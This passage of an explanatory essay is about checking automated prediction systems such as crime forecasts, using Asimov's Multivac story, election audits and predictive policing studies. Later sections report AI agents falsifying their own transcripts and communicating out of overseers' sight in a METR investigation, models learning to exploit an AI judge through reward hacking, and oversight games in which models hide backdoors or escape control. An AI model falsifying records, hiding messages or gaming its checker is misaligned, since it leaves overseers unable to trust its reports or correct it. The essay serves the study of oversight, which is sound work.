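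Some critics reject sampling altogether. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, after a Senate race that the Democrat James Talarico won by about 12 points. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes the activist Joe Oltmann, who wrote, "A dice roll is not an audit," and demanded a full hand count. The former television correspondent Lara Logan also wanted officials to check every paper ballot and investigate whether the voters were eligible.

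The first demand is easy to meet in a race with such a large margin, since a modest sample would very probably reveal miscounting on the scale needed to reverse the result. But comparing a ballot with a machine count cannot show whether the person who cast it was entitled to vote. North Carolina runs a separate audit to check eligibility, according to the State Board's *Post Election Audit Report March 2026* (2026).

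A full check can still find rare errors that a sample can miss. In November 2026, a company used software to check the images of all 4.2 million ballots in Georgia and found 204 with discrepancies, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). A random sample the size of Colorado's would have included, on average, fewer than one of the 204. Missing them would not affect the outcome of a statewide race, but it would matter if each discrepancy could put someone in jail.

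### What could replace the paper ballot?

An election audit works because the voter's choices exist on paper, separately from the machine's count. The auditors must read the part of that paper that the voter could check before casting the ballot. In Georgia, scanners count votes from a QR code, which voters cannot read, but auditors check the printed words, as Homan (2026) described in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*.

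A crime prediction has no equivalent that covers the whole entry, but checkers can compare the facts behind it with original records such as birth certificates, court judgments and bank statements. These records have to come from outside the system, because copies in its files may contain the same mistake. The staff who reran the Manners calculation used the same information again, so the rerun was not an independent check.

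The person named in the entry can also check the facts, much as a voter can check a printed ballot. Reed could have told an officer within a minute that the debts were not hers, and the officer could then have asked her bank. Officers can't always consult the person, because a warning may help someone who is planning a crime. But once they have detained someone, they have little reason to withhold the basic facts from that person.

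None of these records can show whether a probability of 14 percent was right. To check this, the overseer has to wait and compare many such predictions with later events, which is difficult if officers have already acted on them. A sample can therefore show on the day of the report that about 2 percent of entries are based on a mixed-up file, but not that the other 98 percent have sound probabilities.

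An election also has one outcome, and its margin determines how much error is tolerable. Gulliman's report leads to thousands of separate decisions, so he has to choose the tolerable error rate himself. He could decide in advance that officers may act on a group of entries only if a sample rules out an error rate of 2 percent. That takes 149 clean entries, or more if some contain mistakes. If the sample fails, the checkers would examine a larger one and eventually, if needed, every entry in the group. As in an election audit, weak evidence would lead to more checking, regardless of how worried Gulliman felt.

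### Who draws the sample

The overseer has to control how the sample is chosen, because staff who choose it can leave out entries that would embarrass them. Even honest staff may pick files that are complete and easy to find. If staff don't choose the sample but learn early which files are in it, they can tidy those files before the check, and the sample will no longer represent the rest.

The system should not choose the sample either. In Asimov's story, Multivac picks the winners of the stadium tickets, and Othman concludes that it also picked the Manners family for its own purpose. A real system can bias a sample without any such purpose. If its software fails to load certain files, they may be missing from both the report and any sample it draws.

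American election officials roll dice to select ballots for audits so that nobody can know the selection before the roll. For Colorado's 2025 audit, they rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting and entered the resulting 20-digit number into open-source software that selected the ballots, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Anyone with the software and the list of ballots can repeat the calculation, because the same number always produces the same selection.

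Gulliman could do the same each morning. He would get the complete numbered list and its hash first, so that nobody could alter an entry after learning it had been selected. He would then roll the dice himself and run the selection on a computer that neither Multivac nor Othman's staff controlled. The checkers would have to examine exactly the entries selected. If they could not find a file, they would count that entry as a mistake, because replacing it with one that was easier to find would leave the worst-kept files unchecked.

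## How can predictions be checked when officials act on them?

Gulliman has to compare large groups of predictions with later events to test the probabilities in his report. This comparison measures *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for the worst possible forecasts.

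Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 20 percent chance, and two of them occur. The score is

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16.

If the forecaster had given each event 80 percent, the score would be

(2 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.52.

The forecaster who chose 20 percent was calibrated but didn't help anyone identify which two events to prevent. Another forecaster might have given 40 percent to five events, including the two that occurred, and 0 percent to the rest. These forecasts would also be calibrated, but they would score 0.12 and halve the number of events to search.

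In the burglary town, a system that gave every adult a 0.5 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the police decide whom to visit. Its Brier score would still look very good, at about 0.005, just as a blank report looks 99.5 percent accurate. An overseer can learn little from a score for a rare crime without comparing it with the score of a useless forecast like this one.

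### Prevented, or never coming?

These tests are harder to use once the police act on the forecasts. The town's 200 entries had an average probability of 15 percent, so about 30 burglaries should follow if nobody interferes. Suppose officers visit all 200 people and only 10 burglaries follow. The superintendent could explain this in two ways.

| | Forecasts right, visits work | Forecasts too high, visits useless |
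|---|---|---|
| Burglaries that were coming | 30 | 10 |
| Burglaries that the visits prevented | 20 | 0 |
| Burglaries that happened | 10 | 10 |

He should continue the visits if the forecasts were right. But if they were three times too high, his officers are bothering 200 people for nothing. He can't tell which is true from his records, because they look the same either way.

Scoring the forecasts against the 10 burglaries would make a good system look bad, because the more burglaries the visits prevented, the more correct forecasts would look like false alarms. A supplier could just as easily make the opposite mistake by counting each burglary as a correct prediction and each quiet night as a burglary prevented, so that no outcome would count as an error.

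### Predictions that change their own outcome

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that 20 percent of a group of borrowers would default if charged a high interest rate, and 5 percent if charged a low one. A bank would be right if it forecast 20 percent and charged the high rate, or if it forecast 5 percent and charged the low rate. Both forecasts are calibrated, so a bank that chose the high rate could compare its forecasts with actual defaults for years without discovering that it had caused three quarters of them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a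 predictor can be calibrated to the outcomes it brings about and still have the worst possible expected score on them.

A crime forecast can be wrong because of how police respond to it. Suppose a man has a 40 percent chance of committing a burglary if police leave him alone and a 4 percent chance if an officer visits, and officers visit everyone whose forecast is 10 percent or higher. Any forecast of 10 percent or higher will be wrong because the visit lowers his chance to 4 percent, and any lower forecast will be wrong because without a visit his chance stays at 40 percent.

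If the supplier retrained this system each month on the previous month's results, the forecast could swing back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining stabilizes under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in outcomes. A threshold for action can break this condition, because officers would visit someone's home when the forecast rises from 9.9 to 10 percent.

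When a forecast affects the outcome, an accurate forecast may not get the best score. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that responds to the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent if the forecaster says 50 percent, and rises by one percentage point for every five the forecaster adds. A forecast of 75 percent is then exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.188. A forecast of 83 percent is wrong, because it raises the chance to only about 77 percent, but it scores slightly better, at 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An overseer who paid a supplier by Brier score could therefore be paying for forecasts that make events more certain, including events nobody wants.

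*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions. Stating what each forecast assumes is part of the remedy. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates a forecast of what would happen without the system from the outcomes once people use it. In the town, an entry could give two probabilities, 40 percent if nobody visits and 4 percent if an officer does. Both could be right, but the police would see only one of the two outcomes for each person.

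### Outcomes that nobody sees

The missing outcomes matter more because they are often not missing at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes why, using the example of bail. The court learns whether a defendant comes back for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 9 of them fail to appear. If she had released all 100, anywhere from 9 to 49 could have failed to appear. A tool that rated all 100 can be tested only on the 60 she released, who are probably the safer ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that defendants may also stay in jail because they cannot pay the bail the judge has set, so some outcomes are missing because of poverty.

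Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had the same problem when he advised a company that made small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls that he could check the software when it was stricter than the loan officers, because the company knew whether those borrowers had repaid. He could not check it when it was more lenient, because the company had not made those loans.

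Researchers can check a tool's predictions by using differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose two judges receive similar cases, and one releases 90 of every 100 defendants while the other releases 70. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 that the tool rates as riskiest, and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. They know the outcome for everyone in both groups because all of them were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method *contraction*. It cannot test predictions about people whom every judge would jail, such as offenders who are not eligible for bail, an example given in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). In the burglary town, the equivalent would be entries so alarming that no officer would ignore them.

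D'Amour discusses another method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which a lottery decides whether the judge sees the tool's advice. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases with the advice and 1,000 without, and release 700 people in each group. With the advice, 84 of those released fail to appear, compared with 105 without it. Because of the lottery, both groups contain about the same number of people who would fail to appear if released. Even without knowing that number, we can infer that the judges with the advice jailed about 21 more of these people and about 21 fewer people who would have appeared.

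The result shows whether the advice helps the judges, which is what an overseer usually wants to know. It gives only a range for how well the tool would do alone, because the judges jailed some people whom the tool would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

### The predictions that Plainfield ignored

A rare set of predictions that hardly anyone acted on comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its police bought software from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, to predict where and when crimes would happen, not who would commit them. The software made about 80 predictions a day, each for one type of crime in a box about 500 feet square during a police shift of just over 11 hours.

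The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how reporters compared these predictions with crime reports. They asked 38 police departments when officers had visited the predicted places, but only Plainfield supplied enough records. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions, and officers went to 129 of the boxes during the predicted shift. The reporters excluded those predictions and checked the other 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in the box during that shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged each box to 600 feet square.

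Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions were correct, which is less than half a percent. The two most common types did as follows.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 5,766 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6 percent | 0.1 percent |

The reporters left out the boxes that officers visited, so deterrence by a visiting officer cannot explain why no crime occurred in the rest. The test is also fairer because, according to Plainfield officials, the police never used the software to direct patrols and the 129 visits were coincidences. If officers had chosen which predictions to ignore, they might have ignored the weakest ones, which would have made the software look worse than it was.

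Among the visited boxes, 44 predictions of robbery or assault and 37 of burglary had no matching crime. At the rates in the table, 81 unvisited boxes would have had about 0.3 matching crimes in total, so a supplier might greatly overstate the effect of the visits by counting all 81 as crimes deterred.

Unreported crime makes the software look less accurate, because a correct prediction counts as wrong if the victim never tells the police. The Markup cites a 2019 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 41 percent of victims of violent crime had reported it. If the same was true in the predicted boxes, the success rate for robbery and assault would rise from 0.6 to about 1.4 percent. Even if victims reported only one crime in ten, fewer than 1,000 of the 23,631 predictions would have been correct, or about 4 percent. But the reporting rate in those boxes is unknown and may differ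 between neighbourhoods. Patrols can also increase how many crimes people report, which is another reason to leave out the boxes that officers visited.

Half a percent is still a slightly unfair measure of the software. It made 80 predictions a day, but people reported only 336 crimes of the predicted types during the whole period, so even perfect software would have had a success rate of about 1.4 percent if each crime matched one prediction. A better test is the share of those crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent, although The Markup considers this less useful for judging a tool meant to direct patrols.

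The reporters concluded that the software did slightly better than picking places on a map at random. Police could already do better than that, because crime tends to recur in the same places. One study in Seattle found half of the reported crime on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reports that Geolitica's website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a prediction. A few such successes are to be expected among 23,760 predictions.

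### How to leave some entries alone

To check its system's predictions, an agency that uses them has to find or create a group of entries that nobody acts on. The easiest to find are those that officers did not reach, perhaps because they were short of staff, but these may be misleading if officers visited the most worrying people first.

The town could also compare people on either side of its threshold. Someone at 9.9 percent is much like someone at 10.1 percent, but only the second person gets a visit. If 10 in every 100 people just below the threshold commit a burglary and 3 in every 100 just above it do, the visits probably stopped about 7 in every 100 from committing one. The police would not have to change what they do. But the comparison needs many people near the threshold, and it doesn't measure how visits affect people at 40 percent.

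A *random holdout* covers the whole list. Each month the town would pick 40 of the 200 entries at random, and officers would not visit those people. If about 6 of the 40 commit a burglary, compared with 8 of the 160 people whom officers visit, the forecasts are about right and the visits prevent two thirds of the burglaries. If only 2 of the 40 do, the forecasts are too high and the visits achieve nothing. Forty entries are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, so the town would have to continue the holdout for perhaps a year.

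Over a year, the holdout would leave 480 entries unvisited. If the visits work, about 48 more burglaries would happen. About 408 people who would not have committed a burglary would also be spared a visit. The officers should not know which names are in the holdout, since they might watch those people anyway.

In a *staggered introduction*, the town would start using the system in one district at a time, in random order. The districts still waiting would show what happens without it. This is easier to defend because every district gets the system eventually, and a large agency may need months to introduce it anyway. But a town has few districts, burglars can cross the boundaries, and the comparison ends when the last district joins. Until then, the system could make forecasts for the waiting districts and hide them from the police. The overseer could later compare these forecasts with what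 happened, knowing that the forecasts had not influenced it.

All these methods depend on a reliable record of what happened. If that record comes from the system's own files, any crime missing from them will be missing from both the forecast and the check. Geolitica's software and The Markup's reporters both relied on crime reports, so both missed unreported crimes. Insurance claims, hospital records and victim surveys can cover some of these crimes. They cost money, often arrive months later and seldom identify the burglar, so they are better for checking totals than single entries. Whoever decides whether a burglary took place should not know what the system predicted, because an officer who expects a burglary may record a broken window as an attempted burglary.

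### Patrol cars in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, used random assignment to test what the police should do with a forecast. Software called HunchLab divided the city into cells 500 feet square and picked the ones where it expected the most crime. The researchers left out the airport and the district with the least crime, and assigned the other 20 police districts at random, five to each of these groups:

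- Officers heard at roll call which cells the software had picked, and paid attention to them when they could.
- Officers in a marked car patrolled only those cells.
- Officers in plain clothes did the same in an unmarked car.
- Officers patrolled as usual, and staff could not see the forecasts.

The patrols lasted eight hours a day. They focused on property crime for about three months in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random assignment, on violent crime for three months in the winter.

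In the districts with marked cars, property crime in the predicted areas was 31 percent lower than expected. It was also 40 percent lower in the eight hours after the patrols ended, so burglars do not seem to have waited for the car to leave. None of the other patrols produced a meaningful reduction. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that the small cells contained too few crimes for a powerful statistical test, and that the effect was probably too small to change the total for a district or the city.

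CrimeSolutions, which rates crime programmes for the US Department of Justice, rated the Philadelphia programme "Ineffective". CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* puts the fall in property crime at 46 percent, not 31, but also reports that violent crime rose by 24 percent with marked cars and by 56 percent where officers were only told about the cells. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the violent crime results were contrary to expectations, and stress that the numbers of crimes were extremely low.

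The control districts show how much crime to expect without the patrols, which allows a fair test of the patrols. But the experiment cannot show that the forecasts were useful, since patrolling any corner with a history of theft might have worked as well. In a 2012 experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, police tested the forecasts by sending special operations to predicted locations in some districts and to clusters of past crimes in others. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, the independent evaluators found no significant difference in property crime, though with so few districts they could easily have missed a real one.

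### When the police should not hold back

To measure a prediction system's accuracy, a town might reasonably decide at random whether to act on some of its burglary predictions. It could not reasonably do this if it had good reason to believe that a man was about to kill his neighbour, because she has not agreed to take part in an experiment and nobody could compensate her afterwards. If an action is likely to prevent death or serious injury, and the agency has the staff to take it, getting a better estimate of the system's accuracy does not justify withholding it.

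Withholding the action is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it works. If the police have officers for only 150 visits, they have to leave out 50 of the 200 people anyway. If they choose the 150 by lottery, they lose only whatever they would have gained by choosing better.

Acting on every entry also needs a justification. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." Clara Reed would have been better off in a holdout. The more an action harms the person named, the harder it is to justify repeating it for years without finding out whether it prevents anything.

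For the gravest crimes, an agency can compare two ways of protecting people, such as warning the potential victim and watching the suspect. This can show which works better, but not how many of the crimes would have happened if the agency had done nothing. The agency may never know whether its murder forecasts are calibrated, and in that case it should not claim that they are.

### The numbers Gulliman and Othman trust

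Gulliman judges his success by the 8 percent fall in the daily lists, but Multivac writes those lists, and they contain predicted crimes rather than actual ones. The lists would also get shorter if somebody raised the probability needed for an entry, or if Multivac left predictions out. Gulliman would learn more by comparing the lists with hospital records of people who had been attacked.

His staff already have some of the evidence needed to test the predictions. When they wait for a low probability to rise, they are allowing for what Othman calls a "spontaneous correction". Records of these cases would show how often a crime given a low probability did not happen even though no one intervened. There would be few such records for murder, because the staff may act at once.

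The Manners case gives Othman a different kind of check, because Multivac recalculates the probability as his staff act.

| What the staff have done | Probability of the attack on Multivac |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12.3 percent |
| Put Joseph Manners under observation, then house arrest | 17.3 percent |
| Arrested him | 22.4 percent |
| Ordered a search for his son Ben | 19.6 percent |
| Traced Ben's question to Multivac and sent officers after him | Under 4 percent |

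If Joseph Manners were the danger, locking him up should have made the attack less likely. Instead, the probability rose each time they acted against him, which was evidence that they were holding the wrong man. Leemy suggested that accomplices were being forced to hurry. Othman replied that accomplices would have scattered, but he had no better explanation and tried harsher measures against Manners. He learned more when he changed the target and gave the order to find the boy. Within minutes, the probability fell for the first time, and he concluded that they were on the right track.

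A real agency could ask its supplier to recalculate a probability after each action, but a rise might not mean that the action had increased the risk. If the burglary system treats contact with the police as a sign of risk, a man's score will go up after every visit, even if the visits are making him less likely to offend. The superintendent could test for this by entering an imaginary visit in a copy of the system. If the score rises, the record of the visit must have raised it, since the man himself has done nothing new.

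Othman cannot run such a test. Officers seize Ben before he reaches the lever, so nobody will know whether 22.4 percent was too high or too low. The reassuring figure of under 4 percent also comes from Multivac, which wanted Ben to succeed if Othman is right about its plan.

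## Can summaries and other AI systems do the reading?

An official who cannot read a long report can have one AI system shorten it and another look for mistakes in it. He then has much less to read, but he depends on two more AI systems.

### Summarising a book in layers

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, explain how they built a system at the AI company OpenAI to summarise whole novels. Their language model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and the novels averaged more than 100,000. They therefore divided the work into steps:

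1. Software cuts the book into short pieces.
2. The model summarises each piece in about a fifth to a tenth of its length.
3. Software joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises them in turn.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read the book, because they compared each summary only with the text it condensed. Training on summaries written by people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

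Suppose a model turns every ten sheets of Gulliman's report into one. The 1,500 sheets become 150, then 15, then a sheet and a half, which he can read in two minutes. If a line on the top sheet puzzles him, he can read the ten sheets it came from, then the ten that one of those summarizes, then the ten original sheets behind one of those. Including the top sheet, that makes 31 sheets, or about half an hour's reading. He has then checked one of the summary's 150 branches down to the original entries.

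To test the system, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. The best model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones on average, though just over 5 percent of them scored six out of seven, a score some human summaries also received. Summaries of whole books also scored well below summaries of single pieces, because mistakes from every layer ended up in the final text.

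Newer models can take in far more text at once, which removes some of the layers. But people now ask them to read records much longer than a novel.

### How a grave entry disappears

The final sheet and a half has room for about 75 lines, or one for every 1,000 entries. If the model divided the lines among kinds of crime in proportion to their frequency, the two thousand or so wife-beatings would get two lines and the destruction of Multivac would get a thousandth of a line.

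A good model would also consider how serious each crime is, but it has to do so at every layer. If it keeps a serious entry 90 percent of the time at each of three layers, the entry has about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of reaching the top. Of 200 serious entries, about 54 would be lost. Even if the model kept them 99 percent of the time at each layer, about six would be lost.

Checking each summary against the text it condensed can miss an omission made in an earlier layer. If the first layer leaves out the threat to Multivac, the second can still summarize the first accurately. Tracing a line from the top summary back to the full report can reveal that the model invented something, but it can't reveal a dropped entry, because there is no line to trace. To find dropped entries, Gulliman has to start with the full report, for example by picking 20 serious entries and looking for each of them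 in the layers above.

A summary can leave out a pattern when no single entry looks important. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which small details gradually build up love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary leaves out a main theme. A crime report could leave out a gang in the same way if the gang's members appeared in ten districts, each listed for a petty offence.

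A piece of text can also mislead when read without its context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Similarly, nobody could interpret the Manners entry correctly without a filing rule that the entry didn't include.

### Links, headings and questions

Links back to the source make a summary easier to check. If each line lists the serial numbers of the entries behind it, Gulliman can look up those entries, and a computer can list every entry that no line cites. But a line such as "thefts fell slightly in most districts" might link to 9,000 entries. If one of them should have had its own line, the link would show only that the summary counted it.

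Fixed headings protect the entries that people already know to be important. Every layer would report the number of entries under each heading and copy the most serious ones unchanged into the layer above. Software can check that the numbers at the top add up to 75,000, as they should. Gulliman's heading for first-degree murder works somewhat like this. The destruction of Multivac might not fit any heading, so the report also needs a heading for entries that fit nowhere else, and someone has to read those in full. The method still fails if the model files the attack on Multivac under damage to public property.

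With free queries, the overseer searches the full report using his own questions. If Gulliman asked which predicted crimes would harm the most people, a good search of an unedited report would find the Multivac entry whichever heading it was filed under. He can also ask questions that his staff did not expect. But he has to think of the question, and a model that misses an entry when summarising may miss it again when searching.

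Another easy check is to summarise the report twice, dividing it in different places each time. Wu and colleagues found that changing where a book was divided changed the summary considerably. If a serious entry appears in only one summary, Gulliman knows that the method can omit such entries.

### How METR read 70,000 messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to read a record of this size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned, most of them far longer than a novel. They had six days at OpenAI's offices.

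The investigators gave most of the reading to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a report. The investigators themselves read many messages and some parts of the transcripts, usually parts the agents had picked out.

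The fixed categories missed some behavior. An early search for deception missed agents that were falsifying parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered the falsification in follow-up work, added a search for it, and eventually found at least 96 cases. A search for deleted messages also revealed a way of communicating that the search for hidden communication had not found.

METR tested whether its records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. In an early set of about 285 transcripts, it found the agent for only 3 of the 15 sampled messages about the attack under investigation. METR reported that the set might be missing important events, and OpenAI supplied a broader set of about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. When METR repeated the test, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100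 messages and a likely author for six more.

The investigators had much less success checking the AI's conclusions. Its reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read the results of some searches. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which made their conduct look better than it was.

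METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work unaided in the time available. This is a reasonable argument for using AI to investigate an incident, but a weaker one for arresting someone based on the AI's report.

### Asking an AI critic

An AI system can also help by criticising an answer instead of shortening it. The model that produced the answer, or a second model, lists specific faults in it, and a person checks each one. For Clara Reed's entry, a useful criticism would be that the debts in her file belonged to a woman with a different date of birth. An officer could check this in a minute or two.

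In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's critiques found more faults in answers without taking appreciably longer. Most of the additional faults were minor, but people also found more of the serious ones. The largest increase was in omissions, which suggests that critics may be able to find some of what a summary leaves out if they can see the original.

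McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained AI critics to review computer code. Evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases for code containing a language model's naturally occurring mistakes. The critics also found more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of one person and one critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

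How the output is presented can also help. *ExCritique* (2026) is an interactive tool that displays AI explanations together with their quality scores. In a short, timed task, participants found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

The faults a critic reports are easier to check than whether it missed any. An officer can look up a date the critic flags, but if the critic flags nothing in an entry, he doesn't know whether the entry is sound or the critic missed something.

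### Making two AI systems argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question and criticize each other's, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. A debater defending a false answer depends on its opponent missing the weak point. If the opponent finds it, the judge has to assess only that point and not the whole subject.

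A typical debate lasts several rounds, and each side can reply to the other's earlier arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also ran debates with the answers swapped between the two debaters, so that neither answer benefited from its position.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate with 507 people and several language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge chose the claim they thought was true and stated how confident they were, then read a debate between two copies of the same model and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

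Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve when they instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers. This supports the idea that an opponent helps, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so an overseer could not safely base arrests on the judgments people reach after such a debate.

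Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 percent. The results were more encouraging in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where language models, each given a persona, judged claims about COVID-19 with 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. The two studies used different claims and models, so AI judges may do better on some subjects than on others.

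Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) casts some doubt on whether it is, although it studied conversations with a single AI system, not debates. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the AI persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. It was relatively less successful at arguing for a falsehood when they were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong.

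An overseer who knows little about a subject therefore shouldn't rely on a single persuasive adviser. Hearing someone argue against that adviser may still help, since in Carro and colleagues' study, judges who began with less confidence gained more from debate.

### When the system outgrows its checker

These methods have to keep working as the overseen systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one language model tries to get past another. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the opponent's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

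1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

At equal ratings this is one half, and at a gap of 400 points it is 1/11, or about 9 percent. But a model that is 400 points better in general may be ahead by more or less than that in a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore measured how skill at each game rose with general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

They also allowed oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80 percent chance each would give only a 51 percent chance overall. With the best number of stages for each game, they estimated the following chances of success when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer.

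| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 percent |

Debate appears to do best, at 51.7 percent, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the overseer has hardly any control left. The rates fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger.

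The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models tried to evade control only because the researchers told them to, so the figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting how often a real overseer would fail. In most of the debate tests, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained little. This is encouraging because an agency could then improve its oversight by using a better judge.

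A system can also learn to exploit its checker during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. After a while the judge accepted more and more answers, but fewer of them were right.

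They then added a critic, which they rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault.

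The supplier of a crime prediction system could cause the same problem by training it to get its entries approved by an AI checker. The checker would approve more entries each month, and Gulliman might think the report was improving.

### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic may object that Gulliman would have the same problem with an AI checker. If he can't trust Multivac without checking it, he can't trust the checker without checking it too, and a second checker for the first would need a third.

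He can break this chain by testing the checker on planted mistakes, as he would test a person. If it misses 20 out of 200, it misses about 10 percent of mistakes of that kind. People can prepare the test in far less than the 6,250 hours they would need to check each day's report themselves.

The test results apply only to cases like those in the test. METR had to estimate when agents had taken particular actions, and it tested its method by hiding times it already knew. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. But these cases were easier because the known times tended to be close together. With few known times nearby, the errors could be much larger, and the worst was about nine hours. Similarly, a checker that catches 90 percent of mixed-up files might catch almost none of the mistakes that depend on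 an obscure filing rule.

Gulliman would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed either system. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, an unchanged judge became less reliable because the model it was judging had learned to exploit its weaknesses.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second AI checker helps less if it misses the same mistakes as the first, as with two people confirming a face match. If each checker misses 10 percent of mistakes, the pair misses 1 percent when the misses are independent and 10 percent when both miss the same ones.

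Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of mistakes and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With 1,500 faulty entries a day and *m* = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation | Share both checkers miss | Faulty entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 15 |
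| 0.2 | 2.8 percent | 42 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 percent | 96 |
| 1 | 10 percent | 150 |

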